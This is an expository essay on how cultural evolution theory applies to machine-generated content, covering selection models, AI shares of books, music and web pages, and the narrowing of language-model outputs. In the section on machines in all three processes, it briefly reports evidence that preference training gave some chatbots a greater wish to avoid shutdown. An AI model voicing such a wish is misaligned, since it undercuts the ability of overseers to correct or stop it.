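# Selection Pressures on Culture When Most Content Is Machine-Generated

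## How culture evolves and where machines enter

Cultural evolution is the study of how culture changes as people learn from one another. Researchers usually treat culture as information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) presents Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition as typical. They define culture as information that people acquire from others, through teaching, imitation and similar means, and that can affect their behavior. A single item of this information, such as a phrase, a recipe or a norm about tipping, is a cultural trait. Most traits exist in several variants, and over time some variants become common while others die out.

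Until recently, people did nearly all the work of making variants, altering them in retelling and choosing which to repeat. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, music or video on request) now makes variants at very low cost, and other software ranks what people see. The older theory of cultural evolution is the place to start in working out which traits will spread under these conditions, because it distinguishes causes of change that look the same from outside.

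The idea that culture evolves goes back to Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that favoured words survive in a struggle for existence, and meant it literally. Mesoudi (2024) recounts in *Cultural Evolution* that the mathematics came a century later in two books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and one by Boyd and Richerson (1985). *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* credits Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman with two main concepts: cultural selection, in which some traits reproduce better than others, and cultural drift, in which traits change by chance.

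### One status update through all three processes

In 2009 Facebook had no button for sharing a friend's status update, so users had to copy the text and post it again, often with changes. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed thousands of these copied texts through more than 460 million postings. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and ended with a request that readers who agreed post it for the rest of the day.

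Variation is the presence of different versions in a population. Some users added "thinks that" to the beginning so that the sentence followed on from their name. Some replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours". Others wrote joke versions, saying that nobody should be frozen in carbonite because they can't pay Jabba the Hutt, or that nobody should go without a beer.

Transmission is the passing of a trait from one person to another, including any loss or change along the way. About 89% of the copies of this text were exact and 11% contained an edit. Later copies inherited the edits, so whole branches of the family tree carried "24 hours". Where people edited depended partly on the tool they used. Across all the texts, a four-word run from the middle of the most popular version appeared in 70% of the other versions, but the last four words appeared in only 50%, probably because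 people cut the selection short or typed something at the end.

Selection happens when people adopt some variants more than others because of the variants' features. Adamic and colleagues compared versions of the same text with and without particular phrases. Versions containing "paste if you agree" were on average 2.8 times as common as versions without it. Versions that taunted readers by saying most wouldn't copy the text but a worthy few would got about 11 copies each, compared with an average of 7. The version people posted also varied with their politics. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted the health care version averaged −0.87, while people who posted a version blaming Obamacare for rationing care averaged +0.96.

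A large count alone is weak evidence of selection. Users made over 470,000 exact copies of the basic wording and 60,000 of the "thinks that" version, but the basic wording also appeared early. Adamic and colleagues found that the Yule process, a model without selection, reproduces the distribution of popularity in most of the texts. In that model, every copy has the same chance of producing another, and a fixed fraction of copies contain an edit. Drift still leaves a few variants with enormous numbers of copies.

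### Fitness is a count

The cultural fitness of a variant is the average number of copies or descendants it leaves. Fitness can also be counted for people, as in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020), where a singer's fitness is the number of learners whose singing that person influences. Neither measure includes truth, quality or benefit to anyone. One chain letter in the Facebook data spread by threatening that a dead girl with a knife would visit anyone who failed to repost it. People posted a hybrid of this letter and another chain letter more than 300 times.

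Fitness can go along with quality. In science, hypotheses that predict well tend to gain adherents because scientists check predictions. The same hypothesis may have quite different fitness among people who reward a good story. A variant's fitness depends on who is copying it, so it can change suddenly when the copiers change, even if the variant stays the same. Fitness also doesn't track biological success. Nettle gives the example of career prestige in industrial societies, where imitation will spread small families if the people whom others imitate most have fewer children.

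The count is often hard to make because people argue and revise, and influence runs in both directions, so there may be no clear parent or offspring. Nettle suggests that a populist policy may win people over at first hearing and lose them after sustained argument, in which case its fitness depends on when one counts. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that traits work in clusters. Ripped jeans have at various times signalled poverty, punk rebellion and casual good taste, and the reasons for wearing them changed as the traits around them changed.

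### Why people copy one variant rather than another

Researchers in Boyd and Richerson's tradition explain selection by biases in learning, where "bias" means any departure from copying at random. The most direct is content bias, a tendency to attend to, remember or pass on some material because of its content. Emotional material and information about social relationships are common examples of what people favor in this way.

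Mesoudi's online tutorial has a minimal version, *Model 3*. People hold trait A or trait B. In each generation everyone looks at one random person from the generation before, and a holder of B who sees A switches with probability s. If p is the share of people with A, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p + s · p(1 − p)

With s = 0.1 and A starting at 1%, A takes about 48 generations to reach half the population. Growth is slow at first, fastest at the halfway mark, and slow again near the end, because switching requires both people who have A and people who don't yet have it. So a variant with an advantage can look like a failure for a long time. The S-shaped curve suggests content bias but does not prove it, since other processes produce the same shape.

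People also choose whom to copy. *Model 4*, from the same tutorial, lists people who are successful, old, high in status or of the learner's own gender as possible choices. Learners who copy a successful person may pick up traits that had nothing to do with the success. Boyd and Richerson showed that copying prestigious people can also push a trait to ever greater extremes, such as larger and larger mansions.

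Frequency dependence means that a variant's success depends on how common it already is. If 60% of the people around a learner use a certain greeting, a learner who copies at random will adopt it 60% of the time. A learner who adopts it 80% of the time is conforming (positive frequency dependence), while one who adopts it 40% of the time is favouring rarer greetings (negative frequency dependence). Conformity keeps a majority in place even when individuals copy badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using a model by Joseph Henrich and Boyd. It can also preserve differences between groups, whereas a preference for rarity maintains several variants within one group.

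### Attractors

All of these biases concern which variant people pick. Dan Sperber, an anthropologist, argued in the 1990s that much of culture gets its direction from how people rebuild what they have picked. A guest who enjoys a Victoria sponge and bakes one at home without ever seeing the host's recipe works back from the taste, using what they already know about cakes. If most people's background knowledge pushes their versions the same way, the versions will drift towards a common form, called a cultural attractor. Despite the name, an attractor need not appeal to anyone. If an engineering problem has only a few workable solutions, designs will drift towards them whatever engineers like.

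*Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its argument clearly with the sounds of borrowed words. When English words enter Hawaiian, b and f become p, v becomes w, r becomes l, and many consonants, including t, d, s, z and g, become k. Speakers fit each word to the sounds of their language without needing to choose between pronunciations. Acerbi and colleagues also simulated populations of items scattered over a square, where each new item was a reworking of an old one. When the reworking tended towards the centre, the population settled into a stable cluster, though the simulation contained no faithful copying and no preference for any variant.

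The difference between this view and Boyd and Richerson's approach is mostly one of emphasis. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, find "no insurmountable theoretical disagreement". Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, thinks most researchers accept that learning both preserves and transforms culture, but that merging the two approaches would be a mistake. The distinction matters in practice for machine-made content. Language models have their own attractors, which experimenters have measured, and changing a platform's ranking rules will not remove a bias that models introduce when they rewrite content.

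### The arithmetic of change

Selection alone follows the replicator rule. A variant's new share of the population equals its old share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness:

x′ = x · w / w̄

Only differences in relative fitness change the variants' shares. If every variant doubled its copies, the shares would stay the same, so cheap production changes them only where it favours some variants over others. The content-bias model above is a special case in which the fitness of A exceeds that of B by exactly s at every step. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) uses a version that also includes the probability that a learner who hears variant j ends up with variant i, so the same calculation covers alteration.

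The Price equation, which George Price devised for biology, keeps selection and alteration apart. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, built a general framework for culture on it, and Nettle writes it in this form:

w̄ · Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait, w is fitness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from one generation to the next. The covariance measures selection and is positive when items with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average change in the trait between an item and its copies, weighted by how many copies the item leaves.

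In a hypothetical stream of posts, half are cheerful. The variable z is 1 for a cheerful post and 0 for any other, so its average is the share of cheerful posts. Cheerful posts leave 1.2 copies each on average and the others leave 0.8, so the mean fitness is 1.0. Whoever passes the posts on also rewrites some of them, which makes 10% of the copies of non-cheerful posts cheerful.

| | Cheerful | Other |
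|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copies per post | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Share after selection | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share after rewriting | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Selection adds 0.10 to the cheerful share. Rewriting adds a tenth of 0.40, which is 0.04. The share rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

The two terms can also work in opposite directions. Suppose that rewriting instead turned 20% of the copies of cheerful posts gloomy and left the others alone. Selection would still add 0.10, but rewriting would subtract 0.12, so the cheerful share would fall to 0.48 even though cheerful posts leave 50% more copies than gloomy ones. Nettle simulated something similar with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. In one run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs and simplified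 those. Songs grew simpler along almost identical curves in all three runs, so an observer could not tell from the trend alone whether learners preferred simple songs, complex songs, or neither.

A few experiments separate selection from alteration by removing one of them. In a transmission chain, each participant reworks the previous participant's output, so every version has exactly one descendant and selection cannot act. These chains still produce regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms within a few generations, which Nettle takes as a sign that alteration drives much of cultural change. MacCallum and colleagues isolated selection by letting the public choose among computer-generated tunes, with no human retelling, and the tunes still moved towards features common in human music. Eriksson and Coultas measured both forces for disgusting stories and found that both favoured disgust.

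The equation is an identity that divides a past change into parts, provided we know which items descend from which. It does not forecast future change, because the fitnesses may be different next time.

### Machines in all three processes

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, apply this scheme to AI. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argue that machines now act on variation, transmission and selection together. *Technohybridism* (2026) mentions a rival description by Farrell and colleagues, who class large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as cultural and social technologies. Print transmits culture and markets select it, so the comparison covers much of the same ground, but a printing press, unlike an AI model, does not generate the content it transmits.

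The best-documented case of a machine adding variation to culture is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move it had given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it improved sharply after the match. Players adopted the machine's moves and also found new ones that neither they nor AlphaGo had played before. This example is encouraging but probably unusual, because Go has a score and bad moves lose games. AlphaGo also learned largely by playing against itself. A language model starts much closer to existing culture, because developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human text.

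Chatbots take part in cultural transmission whenever they explain, summarise, translate or edit. Brinkmann and colleagues expect gains in fidelity, since a model can hold more of the written record than any teacher and answer questions about it. They also expect losses. A model trained on little text from a community may erode that community's distinctive forms when it edits their writing. This is alteration in the Price equation's sense, and it would continue even if readers preferred the old forms.

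Selection works at several levels. Machines choose content for people, mainly through recommender systems, which predict what each user will respond to and rank or suggest items accordingly. Many of these systems automate the human biases described earlier. Some match new items to what a user liked before, as content bias would. Some rank by popularity, which is positive frequency dependence, and some recommend what similar users chose. The "who to follow" feature on Twitter, now X, most benefited the accounts that were already the most popular. Platforms generally earn money from engagement, measured by reactions such as clicks and watch time, so their systems tend to favour content that draws those reactions.

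People in turn select machine behaviour. In preference training, raters compare a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose studying this as cultural selection acting on AI. The parallel is close, because a habit of speech that raters like becomes more common in the model's later output, whether or not it is accurate. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that such training made some chatbots express stronger political views and a greater wish to avoid shutdown, though nobody had asked for either. Customers also select when they choose one model over another for its price or convenience.

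Selection also acts between people and machines as producers. Speed and cost favour machines, but readers can value human authorship in itself. They may find a machine's message of sympathy more empathic than a person's, yet value it less once they learn that a machine wrote it.

In the cheerful posts example, a ranking system could be the source of the 1.2 and the 0.8, and a language model could do the rewriting. Their effects are much harder to tell apart on a real platform than in the table. A model that writes a post from scratch draws a little on an enormous number of earlier texts, and Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark about such ancestry, that with too many parents there are no parents at all. Brinkmann and colleagues say that working out how much cultural change comes from algorithms is an open challenge. Research on "filter bubbles", the idea that ranking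 systems shut users in with views they already hold, illustrates the difficulty. Early researchers treated the algorithm as the decisive cause, but later studies gave more weight to what users chose to click on.

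## How much content machines produce and how much of it reaches people

Publishing a work always takes money, or at least the author's time. A writer or record label will usually go ahead when they expect the work to earn enough to justify what they put in. When generative AI reduces the time and money required, more works become worth making. Most of these have very small expected audiences, since works with large expected audiences were already worth making.

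In a hypothetical book market, the most promising idea earns $100,000, the second earns $50,000, and the nth earns $100,000/n. If a book costs $1,000 to produce, publishers publish the first 100 ideas, because the hundredth only breaks even. If a book costs $10, they publish the first 10,000.

| | $1,000 per book | $10 per book | $10 per book, same total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles published | 100 | 10,000 | about 5,600 |
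| Total revenue | $519,000 | $979,000 | $519,000 |
| Average revenue per title | $5,190 | $98 | $92 |
| Revenue of the best title | $100,000 | $100,000 | $56,000 |

If new titles take no sales from old ones (middle column), revenue still less than doubles while the number of titles grows a hundredfold. If readers instead spend the same total as before and divide it among the titles in proportion to their appeal (last column), about 5,600 titles cover their costs. The best one earns 44% less than it used to, even though hardly any of its new competitors sells much. Real markets probably fall somewhere in between, because cheap books may attract some new readers but don't give people more time to read.

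The example also assumes that publishers can rank ideas in advance. They often guess wrong, so some works that looked hopeless will turn out to be popular. Cheap production allows these works to be published, which is a benefit provided that readers can find them.

Selection matters more when content is easy to produce. Suppose a tenth of all books end on a cliffhanger, and readers have time for 100 books. If only 100 books exist, readers read all of them, including the ten with cliffhangers, whatever their preferences. If 10,000 exist, 1,000 have cliffhangers, and all or none of the 100 books people read could be among them, depending on how a shop ranks its books. Authors produce the same mix of books in both cases, but in the second case that mix doesn't reliably predict what people read.

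### Books

Self-published fiction on Amazon comes close to this example, because listing a book there is nearly free and no editor decides what to accept. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 14,419 self-published genre-fiction ebooks, such as romances and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran an AI detector on the full text of each book and matched the books to daily sales records. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether AI had written any of the text.

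AI-heavy books, those with more than 25% AI text, made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales in a launch window that ended 90 days after release. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and accounted for 71.7% of sales. By these shares, the average AI-heavy book sold a little over half as many copies as the average book with no detected AI text. The gap was wider among the best-selling 5% of titles, where AI-heavy books made up 10%.

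AI-heavy books nevertheless gained ground. Their share of all observed sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Producers can add as many new titles as they like, however badly the last ones sold. The replicator rule doesn't allow for this. It assumes that every item descends from an earlier one of the same type, so a type of book that sells half as well as its rivals should become rarer. If AI-heavy books kept selling about half as well per title, they would outsell books without AI text once they outnumbered them by about two to one. The ratio would probably have to be higher, because the extra titles would sell worse than the earlier ones if the entry-cost argument is right.

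An author identified as "Coral Hart" reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. Few writers could live on 250 sales of a book that took them six months, but Hart released one about every two days. Most authors who kept using AI also increased their monthly output (287 of the 385 who released further AI-heavy books after their first).

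Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect on other books "dilution". From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative catalogue in their sample grew 38.3-fold, the number of titles selling in a quarter 19.2-fold, and quarterly revenue 8.9-fold. Because their sample begins in January 2023, even a constant rate of release would have made the catalogue 13 times as large by the thirteenth quarter. The average quarter therefore brought about three times as many books as the first. This roughly matches a study they cite by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that new releases almost tripled after 2022. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran their detector on 1,000-word previews and found that the books it flagged had lower ratings and weaker sales.

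Comparing the number of titles with revenue also exaggerates dilution if books sell best when they are new, because an ageing catalogue would earn less per title even without AI. The launch-window figures avoid this problem. Revenue per selling book was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI titles cannot be the only reason the average fell. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI reached that genre latest and least. Dilution would produce this pattern, but a change in readers' tastes could also have raised fantasy revenue.

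### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes figures for both uploads and listening. Its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. The share was roughly 10% in January 2025 and 18% that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and about 44% in spring 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The Next Web also says that AI tracks exceeded half of all June uploads, but Deezer's notes claim this only for peak days.

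AI-generated tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters use bots or fake accounts to play tracks and collect the royalties. If the 85% figure still held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Low demand won't deter people who upload tracks for fraud, because they don't need an audience. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it catches.

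The gap between AI music's share of uploads and its share of streams reflects more than listeners' taste. Since 2025 Deezer has removed every track it detects as AI-generated from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and the company says this is why so few people hear them. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that over 42 million tracks were excluded between January 2025 and August 2026. Streams also include decades of older music, so this year's new human recordings would also have a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Isolating taste would require comparing human and AI tracks that arrived in the same week and that the service recommended equally often.

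Some AI music reaches listeners on services with other rules. Deezer (2026) found at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the about 53,000 people who joined from other platforms in October 2026. One track is a low threshold, however, and Michigan Public reports no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. Deezer also announced stricter selection in July 2026, saying it would delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud and any that nobody had streamed for six months.

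### The web

Counting machine-written web pages is harder than counting tracks, because AI detectors make many more mistakes with text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = p · s + (1 − p) · f

and so

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text, a 20% flag rate means that about 23% of pages are AI-generated. With the same detector, a 5% flag rate means that less than 1% are AI-generated and about nine in ten flags are mistakes.

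In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, made between January 2019 and August 2026. Hardly any pages from before 2022 could have come from a capable language model, so the researchers treated any that were flagged as AI-written as errors. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of these early pages in English and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. To measure how much AI text it missed, they tested it on collections of known origin. It caught 72% of the fully AI-written English texts in one collection, but only 36% of those in other languages. They then estimated the true share of AI-generated pages separately for different languages, lengths, domain types and positions in the web's network of links, and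 weighted the results to represent the whole archive.

By August 2026, about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share varied widely across the web.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
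| Most linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The most linked tier contains a few hundred large sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The least linked tier contains the sites of small businesses, local groups and individuals, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Adjusting for language, length and domain type only slightly reduces the difference between the tiers. The two least linked tiers held about 70% of the pages and accounted for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021.

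A page's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Averaged over all the snapshots, such a person would spend 30% of their time in the most linked tier, which has only about 4% of the pages. They would therefore come across AI text less often than the 24% figure suggests. Real readers, who don't click at random, are also more likely to land on a news site than on the rabbit breeder's page.

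The estimate of 24% is less certain than its published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% implies. Visokay and colleagues refitted their model in 16 other ways, and nearly all the reasonable versions gave between 22% and 24%. All of these versions assume that the detectors' error rates changed at most once, after 2021. If detectors have wrongly flagged more and more human writing since then, perhaps because people now write more like chatbots, the model would count some of that change as a rise in AI text. In a small pilot that let the rate of false flags drift freely, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. The second detector does little to reduce this uncertainty, because it performed close to chance on ordinary web pages. The rise since 2022 is too large for a single shift in the detectors' error rates to explain, but its exact size depends on the assumption that those rates shifted at most once.

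### New, old and edited pages

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and archive, but their estimate for English-only pages from the same summer was 32.8%.

Much of the disagreement comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the archive. Without this filtering, they estimate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. That is still more than 10%, but the two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for AI text the detector missed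 or human text it flagged by mistake. The higher estimate is a better measure of how much of the web's readable prose involves AI.

The age of the pages affects the estimated AI share as much as the method does. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, close to the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites in 2025. Old pages stay online and keep the overall share down. For example, if 35% of recent pages involve AI, no older pages do, and recent pages make up two sevenths of the web, the overall share is 10%. The figure for recent pages is rough because, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

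The share also depends on how much AI involvement counts as machine-generated. Both web studies include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited, while Deezer counts only entirely AI-generated tracks. In the Amazon sample, 20% of the books had substantial AI text, but 37% had at least some.

### Where machines already make most of the content

Machines now produce about half or more of the new material in several media. On Deezer, machine-generated tracks have made up at least half of new music on peak days. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, but warns that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. The search-marketing firm Graphite found that nearly half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-generated, a share that stayed about level from early 2025 to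 early 2026.

Graphite's plateau is hard to reconcile with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues measured across the whole web. If the AI share of new pages stays constant, the AI share of all pages should keep rising towards it, but at a slowing rate. A likely explanation is that growth has moved from articles to other kinds of page. Most of the increase came from the web's least linked sites, where a typical page might describe a roofing contractor's services.

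Machines make a much smaller share of what people find and buy. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports another Graphite finding, that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search and 82% of those on ChatGPT and Perplexity. The AI-generated articles tended to rank lower. Some of this gap may come from age, because older articles have had longer to attract links. Established publishers also use less AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers.

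Machines already make most new content in some markets, at least on some days or if content with any AI text counts as machine-made. This is not yet true of the web as a whole, music listening or sales of self-published fiction, though the machine-made share of that fiction market has been rising fast. These figures do not cover video or short social media posts. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind logins or inside apps, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts, so the machine-made share of what people see in social media feeds could be much higher or lower than the share on the open web.

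## Why machine-made content varies less

Machine-written titles probably differ from one another less than older titles do, so a market with a hundred times as many titles would have less than a hundred times as much variety. Asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most language models will usually compare it to a river. This loss of difference across a population of items is called homogenization, and it can happen even if every item is good. It limits what selection can do, because readers and ranking systems can choose only among variants that already exist.

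One model may answer repeated requests in similar ways, different companies' models may give similar answers, and people who use AI may produce more similar work than people who don't. One of these kinds of sameness doesn't guarantee another. If ten models each overused a different metaphor, each model's output would be repetitive, but the ten together would offer some variety. People can also edit or reject what a model suggests, so their work may stay varied even if the suggestions are similar.

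### From prediction to repetition

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each step the model gives a probability p to the word that comes next, and training reduces the average of −log p. The model does best by matching the frequencies in its training text. If 60% of writers in some context compare time to a river, the ideal prediction is 60%, because a prediction of 100% would incur a very large penalty whenever a writer chose something else. This training therefore need not remove much variety by itself. But it combines the habits of millions of writers into one set of probabilities, and everyone who sends the same prompt draws from that set.

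Sampling is the rule for picking words from these probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature, T, favours the likeliest options:

p′ = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 0.9 and discards the rest. Both rules help prevent nonsense, which consists largely of unlikely words, but they also remove some unusual ideas.

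Preference training changes the probabilities themselves. In a common mathematical form, the ideal result is

x′ = x · e^(r/β) / (mean of e^(r/β))

where x is an answer's old share, r is the score raters would give it, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the replicator rule with e^(r/β) as the fitness. The exponential can turn a modest, consistent preference into a large difference in shares.

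Suppose a hypothetical model has learned four metaphors for time. In the table, each of the last three columns applies one change to the first column. For preference training, raters score the river one point above the others and β is 0.5, which multiplies the river's weight by about 7.4. (Real models choose a metaphor word by word, so this is a simplification.)

| | Next-word training | Top-p of 0.9 | Temperature of 0.5 | Preference training |
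|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 63% | 83% | 92% |
| Thief | 25% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Weaver | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Glacier | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that two answers match | 44% | 48% | 71% | 84% |

Raters may well prefer the river metaphor because familiar phrases are easy to read. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the narrowing to this preference for familiar text. Raters also judge only one or a few answers at a time, so they cannot tell that many other people have received the same metaphor.

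The number of users matters too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) points out that people normally hear from many different humans but tend to consult the same model. If a million people asked the model in the last column for a metaphor, about 920,000 would get a river. A friend who chose rivers just as often would reach only a few people.

### Which stage of training loses the variety

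*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reports that researchers most consistently identify post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after next-word training, as the cause of reduced variety. Some of this reduction is intended, since training a model not to give toxic or inaccurate answers also narrows the range of answers it gives.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the stages of post-training separately. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, they generated 16 outputs and measured how much these differed in meaning. The Think version of Olmo 3 reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero versions skip the first two stages and learn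 only from rewards. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the original model's variety.

| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

In the first two versions, the largest loss of variety came before preference training, while the model was learning to imitate example answers. Two other AI models wrote the roughly 2.3 million examples for the Think version. The Instruct version's examples came from more sources, and it had more variety left after that stage, even though its training started from the already narrowed Think model. So raters' taste for the familiar explains only part of the loss, and it seems to be the smaller part in this model family.

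With stories, developers gave up variety but gained quality, at least as judged by a language model, which preferred the finished models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. Sixteen stories from the original model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while 16 from the finished models contained about 2.6. In the Think version's stories, a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so anyone who checked only the wording would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

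Part of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. In one set of programming tasks, 38% of the loss came from correct programs becoming more alike, and the rest came from the removal of wrong ones. In a set of tasks that tested whether models followed instructions, 83% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike.

### What similarity scores measure

Most of this research relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual score for two texts with embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

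similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Researchers average the score over all pairs of answers, so a set of 50 answers has 1,225 pairs to average.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as a request for a motto. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest that models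 may resemble one another because their developers use overlapping data or train on other models' output, but they did not test these explanations.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison by pairing answers from the original research that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Typical pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72, in large part because answers to the same request share a language and a topic and tend to have a similar length and tone. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs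 in the original research, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. The original answers were therefore more alike than different answers to the same request would be, but the comparison with unrelated requests makes the difference look much bigger than it is.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a plot of metaphors about time that shows two main clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers. They collected 750 answers containing such metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model record what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, the sculptor in 18.4%, the pickpocket in 16.4% and the weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original answers, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. One metaphor dominated, followed by a long list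 of rare ones. An average similarity score can't distinguish this pattern from a set of mild rewordings of one idea. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing sameness, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

People may also favor the river metaphor. Heraclitus used it about 2,500 years ago, and people asked to complete "as busy as a" would also give many identical answers. To show that models vary less than people, researchers need human answers to the same prompts.

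### Models compared with people

Davey and colleagues found such answers in a collection of chat messages that volunteers around the world wrote. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt, and had each of 23 open models generate 50 answers to every prompt.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From different people | 0.657 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
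| From the same model | 0.857 |

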